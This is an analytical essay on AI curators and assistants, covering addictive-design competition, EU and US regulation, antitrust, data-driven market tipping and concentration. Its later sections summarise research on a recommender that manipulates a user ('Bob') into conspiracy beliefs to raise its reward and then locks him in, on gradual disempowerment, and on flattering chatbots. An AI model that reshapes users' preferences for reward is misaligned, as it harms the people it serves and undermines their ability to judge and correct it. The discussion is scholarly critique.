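| | App B holds back | App B keeps adding features |
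|---|---|---|
| **App A holds back** | A earns $10 million, B earns $10 million | A earns $6 million, B earns $13 million |
| **App A keeps adding features** | A earns $13 million, B earns $6 million | A earns $9 million, B earns $9 million |

A earns $3 million more by adding features, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore add them and earn $9 million each, although each would earn $10 million if neither did. A law that forbids the features can raise their earnings to $10 million each, but only if breaking it doesn't pay. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to be more than $6 million to outweigh the extra $3 million.

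Companies won't always gain from such a law. If addictive features take time mainly from sleep, the whole industry may earn less without them and will probably fight the rule. Even then, the law prevents the loss of users to rivals that a company would suffer if it dropped the features alone.

The details of a rule matter because companies can compete in ways it doesn't cover. If a law bans autoplay, they may send more notifications. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a separate time limit for each service restrains rivals, but a limit on total screen time barely does. A rule also has to cover every service people could switch to, including new and foreign ones. One advantage of a common minimum over a single curator is that companies can still offer different services above it.

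A duty of loyalty would be broader than a ban on particular features. It would forbid a company from putting its own interests ahead of its users' when it handles their data or designs what they see. Lawyers owe their clients a similar duty. The duty could cover tricks that nobody had thought of when the law was written. It would also help companies that wanted to be loyal, since their competitors could no longer profit from disloyalty.

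Such a duty is vague enough to cover new tricks, but that vagueness also makes it hard to enforce. A court can recognize disloyalty in an assistant that secretly takes money to recommend a hotel. It would have much more trouble deciding whether an entertaining feed is disloyal to someone who enjoys it and sleeps badly. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the deeper objection that a company funded by targeted advertising can't be loyal to its users without changing its business, because it also has duties to its shareholders. If they are right, a loyalty law would have to restrict how companies earn money as well as how they behave.

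### What European and American law requires

The European Union has gone furthest toward a common set of minimum rules. Its Digital Services Act (2022) requires most online platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings and forbids designs that deceive or manipulate users. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to mental wellbeing, and undergo independent audits. They must offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

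In 2024, TikTok agreed under this law to withdraw an EU programme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. This approach targets design directly, but the finding is not final.

The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. The ban could apply to an assistant that tricks someone into a ruinous purchase, but probably not to one that makes millions of people slightly lonelier, because the harm to each person may be too small or too hard to prove.

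The United States has no comparable federal law, and Kapoor and colleagues considered one highly unlikely in 2025. However, New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent agrees. Both define these feeds largely by their use of personal data to select or rank content. This definition is easier to apply than a test of addictiveness, but it could also cover a feed that used a teenager's history to help them get to bed on time.

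### When rivals write the rules themselves

Companies that would all benefit from a common limit might agree on one faster than a legislature could impose it, but their agreement could violate antitrust law. A promise between competitors to stop competing in one way can hurt customers even if it sounds responsible. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court held that they couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

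An agreement between Meta, TikTok and YouTube to end autoplay could face a similar objection. The companies would argue that they were improving their products. A regulator might reply that some users like autoplay, and that the companies had agreed not to compete for them. The agreement could also reduce the supply of advertising and raise its price. A court might still approve it after weighing the benefits to users, but the companies couldn't be sure it would.

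European law allows competitors to cooperate if consumers get a fair share of the benefits and the agreement restricts competition no more than necessary. But it also punishes agreements to hold back quality. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on technology that would clean diesel emissions beyond what the law required. An agreement among AI companies on a low standard of user protection could do similar harm by discouraging companies from doing better.

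Companies can more safely announce their own limits without consulting each other, or jointly ask lawmakers for a rule, which US antitrust law generally permits. American television has had both private and legal limits on advertising. For decades, the National Association of Broadcasters' code limited how much advertising its members showed. The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the limits raised the price of advertising. A judge found one of the code's rules illegal in 1982, and the association gave up its advertising limits. In 1990, Congress passed a law that capped advertising during children's programmes at 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 at weekends.

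## Whether either arrangement lasts and can be corrected

Common rules for competing curators are much less useful once only one curator is left, and that can happen without any merger or misconduct. More users give a curator more data, which improves its predictions, and better predictions attract more users. When this loop leaves one company with nearly all the users, economists say the market has tipped.

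### How a lead in data grows

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, model two free services that take turns to improve. Raising quality by *x* costs a service

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where *D* is its share of users in the previous round, γ is the general difficulty of improving, and α is the importance of data. The second part of the cost is a penalty for having no data on the people who use the other service.

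If γ = 1, α = ½ and each company looks only one round ahead, a company's most profitable improvement raises its market share by a quarter of its current level. A leader with 60% of the market gains 15 points on its turn, while a rival with 25% gains about 6.

| Leader's share of users | Start | Leader's turn | Rival's turn | Leader's turn | Rival's turn | Leader's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
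| Each company keeps its data | 60% | 75% | 69% | 86% | 82% | 100% |
| The companies share their data | 60% | 85% | 60% | 85% | 60% | 85% |

With shared data, each company gains 25 points on its turn whatever its size, so the rival always recovers. Without sharing, improvement stops once the leader has all the users, because the rival can't afford to catch up and the leader has nobody left to win over. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that the market eventually tips from almost any initial gap in quality.

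Society could therefore end up with a single curator that nobody chose for its good intentions and that has little reason to improve. Its dominance could also spread through what Prüfer and Schottmüller call a domino effect. If data from one service make another cheaper to improve, a company that dominates web search might then dominate maps and later shopping.

### Memory and expectations

A personal agent also learns about its own user. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish this from learning across users. A traffic app improves for everyone as more people use it, while a smart thermostat learns the habits of one household. As a service learns about one person, that person has more to lose by leaving, even if the service is free.

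When services learn both from their users' combined data and from each individual user, people may all choose the worse service. Suppose two new assistants are free, and one is worth 1 unit a month more than the other. After a month, an assistant that everyone uses gains 3 units from their combined data, and 2 more for each user it has come to know. People value next month's benefits at 90% of this month's.

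If everyone expects everyone else to choose the worse assistant, nobody has a reason to switch. Someone who tried the better one for a month would gain 1 unit. But when they returned, the popular assistant would have less information about them than if they had stayed, so they would lose 2 units the next month, worth 1.8 today. Someone who left for good would lose 3 units in every later month. The better assistant therefore needs an advantage of at least 1.8 to be sure of winning. If assistants had no memory of individuals, or learned nothing from the crowd, any advantage would be enough.

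Free services can also keep out a newcomer that would eventually be better. Suppose an established assistant has learned all it can and is worth 10 a month, while a new one is worth 5 now but would be worth 12 after a month of everyone's data. If the companies can charge, the newcomer can sell below cost for a month and earn the money back later, and in the model it wins. If both are free and neither remembers individuals, people stay with the established assistant because it is worth more now. In practice, investors may fund more generous free access to a newcomer, which works much like a low price.

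### What keeps a market open

Diminishing returns to data weaken the loop. Prüfer and Schottmüller's result depends on quality having no limit. They acknowledge that if it had one, a smaller company could catch up as the leader approached it. Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning*, a later article for the consultancy Oxera, that the advantages of data are usually weaker and less likely to lock people in than ordinary network effects, such as those of a phone network that is only useful if one's friends are on it.

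Both models also assume that people use one service at a time. Someone who puts the same question to two assistants can compare the answers and lets both assistants learn, which keeps the market from tipping. But in Ichihashi and Kim's model, dividing time among several services also gives each a reason to become more addictive, so this habit may make the services worse.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let a new company start with a capable system, but they don't provide users. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, had 12.1% of visits to the leading assistants' websites in February 2025, soon after its breakthrough, but its share had fallen to 4.2% by October.

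The domino effect can also make a market less concentrated. Google already had a search engine, an email service and the Android phone system when it entered the assistant business, and its Gemini has taken more of the market from ChatGPT than any start-up has. But this is competition between very large companies, and it may leave room for only two or three of them.

### How concentrated AI assistants are

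Estimates of concentration vary widely depending on what they count.

| What the estimate counts | ChatGPT | Largest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to seven assistants' websites, October 2026 | 56.6% | Gemini, 24.7% |
| Assistants' phone apps, early 2026 | 45.3% | Gemini, 25.2% |
| Web and app sessions on six assistants, September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% |

The website figures come from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses data from the analytics company Similarweb. Fortune (2026) reported the app shares, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported the sessions. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once counts as a user of both, but adds ten sessions to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's. Sessions may be the more relevant measure of who shapes what people see.

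A standard measure of market concentration is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. For AI assistants, this number rose from about 1.6 in May 2025 to 2.5 in October 2026 when measured by website visits. Measured by sessions, it is still at most 1.5.

The website figures don't suggest that the market is tipping toward one assistant. ChatGPT's share fell from 79% in May 2025 to 53.7% a year later, then partly recovered. Claude's visits grew more than sixfold in the year to October 2026, reaching 11.7% of the total. But these figures leave out Chinese assistants such as Doubao and assistants built into other products, such as Meta AI.

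Leaving may also be getting harder. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of new users of Claude's website who were still using it six months later rose from 25% to 45%. More people could be staying because the product improved, because they don't want to lose what it remembers about them, or both. More than half still left, so most new users were not locked in.

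### A curator that changes the people who judge it

If one curator ends up serving everyone, whether through market tipping or by design, people can correct it only if they can tell that something is wrong. But they would judge it using information it selected and preferences it helped form. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an AI system should aim at when its own actions change what people want.

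The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each later one at +100.

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each given at the time, and doing nothing earns 0. Over *H* steps, showing him conspiracies throughout earns

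−100 + 100 × (*H* − 1)

This is −100 over one step, 0 over two, 100 over three and 2,800 over 30. A system that looks at least three steps ahead therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the decision looks excellent when judged by his later ratings. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained to maximize engagement over time have much the same objective.

The chance of losing Bob to a rival does little to deter a curator from converting him. If he leaves with some fixed probability after each step, the curator still gains by converting him unless that probability is at least 50%. Competition could still help, because Bob's friends who use other curators may notice that he has changed.

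Using Bob's original preferences as the standard protects him here, but it fails if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns those preferences. The system then keeps him believing the theories and pushes him back if he begins to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again each year may not fix it, because he will say he likes his feed.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and find fault with all of them. One is to serve the preferences people would have developed without the system. This allows for natural changes of mind but rules out helping people develop better preferences than those. Another aim allows the system to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no system. Under that aim, the system can do nothing for Bob, because his two selves disagree completely.

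We can't tell from the numbers alone whether influence is bad, because the same numbers would fit a case where the system introduced Bob to opera, which he hated at first but came to love. People have to judge which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that they can, because friends and teachers manage to help others without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

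A universal curator makes that judgment harder. Several of the eight aims depend on knowing how people would have changed without the system. Researchers can at least estimate this if some people don't use it, but after a generation in which everyone has used the same curator, they would have no comparison group.

### When nobody decides

Having many curators avoids a single source of influence, but competition can still change what people value without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through small steps, with no sudden leap in AI's abilities and no hostile machine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

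1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, artists and audiences.
2. AI systems can increasingly take over these roles, and organizations that use them gain an advantage over those that don't.
3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to them.
4. Losses in one area weaken people's position in others. For example, people with less economic power have less influence on politics, and a changed culture may make them less inclined to object.

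This could happen to culture. Suppose 1% of what circulates online is material that people regret spending time on. It holds attention slightly better than the rest, so competition between curators makes it grow 5% a week relative to the rest. After about 94 weeks, it makes up half of what circulates. If AI systems can create and test new versions every day instead of every week, the same change takes about 94 days. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a curator that refuses to take part loses users' time to its rivals.

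*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single event behind it. Much of the response therefore has to come after companies release their systems, in how society adopts them and supports people who lose their jobs. No developer can fix the problem with an update, the way OpenAI could when ChatGPT began flattering people.

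*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose influence. People losing their jobs might strike, vote for bans or stop buying what AI companies sell, and any of these could interrupt that progress. If the loss of influence is gradual, people also have time to notice it.

Noticing the problem may not be enough, though. The students who would have paid to have everyone leave TikTok understood their situation but stayed on the app. Strikes work only while employers need workers, and eventually they may not. Today's institutions also may not serve people well enough to be worth preserving. If they already respond mainly to a wealthy minority, losing them would matter less, but people would also have less power to prevent it.

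A single curator would solve only part of this problem. Its operator could stop the spread of regrettable material by changing a weight in its ranking, without losing users to a rival. But companies would still compete to replace workers, and governments would still compete for military power. If AI systems wrote most of what the curator recommended, people would also play little part in making their own culture, even if the ranking served their wellbeing.

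### One dominant power or several

Philosophers and economists debated a larger version of this choice long before chat assistants existed. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a set of effectively enforced global norms.

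Bostrom argues for a singleton, a power with no rivals, because competition itself causes some problems. Rival powers may build weapons that none of them wants, or cut back on whatever doesn't help them compete. In an earlier essay on the future of evolution, he warned that unrestrained competition could eventually eliminate art, play and even consciousness if they stopped being useful. He thought only a singleton could reliably prevent this. But he also accepted that a singleton could be bad, and nobody outside it would be strong enough to correct it.

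The economist Robin Hanson has argued for keeping many separate powers rather than forming a world government. A world government could make a mistake that is fatal for everyone, whereas separate societies can try different things and learn from one another's failures. Competition also removes institutions that have grown rigid, which a government without rivals could keep going for centuries.

Bostrom and Hanson disagree partly about which danger is easier to escape. Bostrom's worry is serious if competition destroys something that nobody can restore, and Hanson's if a central authority makes an irreversible error. A universal curator would be less powerful than a singleton, because governments could still shut it down. That protection weakens if the curator also shapes what voters and officials believe about it.

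Bostrom's broad definition allows for a compromise. A worldwide ban on certain addictive features, if regulators could enforce it everywhere, would count as a single power on that question and leave hundreds of curators free to differ on everything else. A mistake in the ban would affect everyone, but it would involve only a few features rather than everything people see.

### Keeping a way back

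A sunset date ends an arrangement unless people renew it. The BBC's charter had one, but in 1946 the government renewed it without a public inquiry. A universal curator would make such an inquiry harder, because people would follow the debate through the curator.

Before the curator launches, lawmakers could set the conditions for renewing its licence. The licence might lapse, for example, if people without the curator turned out to be clearly better off. But fixed conditions can lock in the lawmakers' idea of a good life, much as a system that serves a person's original preferences locks in whatever that person wanted at the start. People would need a way to revise the conditions after debating them through channels the curator doesn't run.

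An expiry date is riskier for rules that bind many competing curators. If a ban on autoplay lapsed automatically, companies would start using autoplay to compete again on a date they all knew in advance. A compulsory review that leaves the ban in force until lawmakers replace it would be safer.

Held-out populations, meaning whole towns that don't use the curator, would provide the missing comparison. But people in one town tend to be alike, so surveying more of them adds less and less information. If 1% of the variation in wellbeing lies between towns, surveying 10,000 people in one town gives about as much information as surveying 100 people chosen from all over the country. With 10,000 people surveyed per town, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 64 towns with the curator and 64 without.

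A large country could manage that, but the towns would have to stay out for years, and their residents would have to agree. Competing curators don't remove the need for such towns, because if all ten push people in the same direction, comparing their users won't reveal it.

Keeping a tested alternative in reserve makes it possible to replace the main curator if it is found to be failing. An unused backup would soon be out of date because it would learn nothing from users, so the reserve curator would need a real audience, perhaps 5% of the population, and access to the main curator's data. It would also need a separate owner and a separately built model, or it might fail in the same way as the main curator.

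With several curators, the others already serve as backups if one fails, but they may be too small to take on all its users. If ChatGPT's website had closed in October 2026 and its visitors had moved to the other six assistants that Momentic counts, those six would have had to handle 2.3 times their usual traffic.

Users can switch assistants more easily if they have a right to take their data with them. In the example with two free assistants, the better one needed an advantage of 1.8 because the popular one's knowledge of each user was worth 2 units. If users could take three-quarters of that knowledge with them, an advantage of 0.45 would be enough. Under a single curator, the same right helps little unless there is a reserve to move to.

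The simulations of profile portability suggested that people with unusual tastes can gain even if they leave their history behind. Someone like Bob might have more reason to leave it behind, because a new curator that receives his whole history will learn that he loves conspiracy theories and may keep showing them to him. A right to leave should therefore let people choose which parts of their history to take with them.
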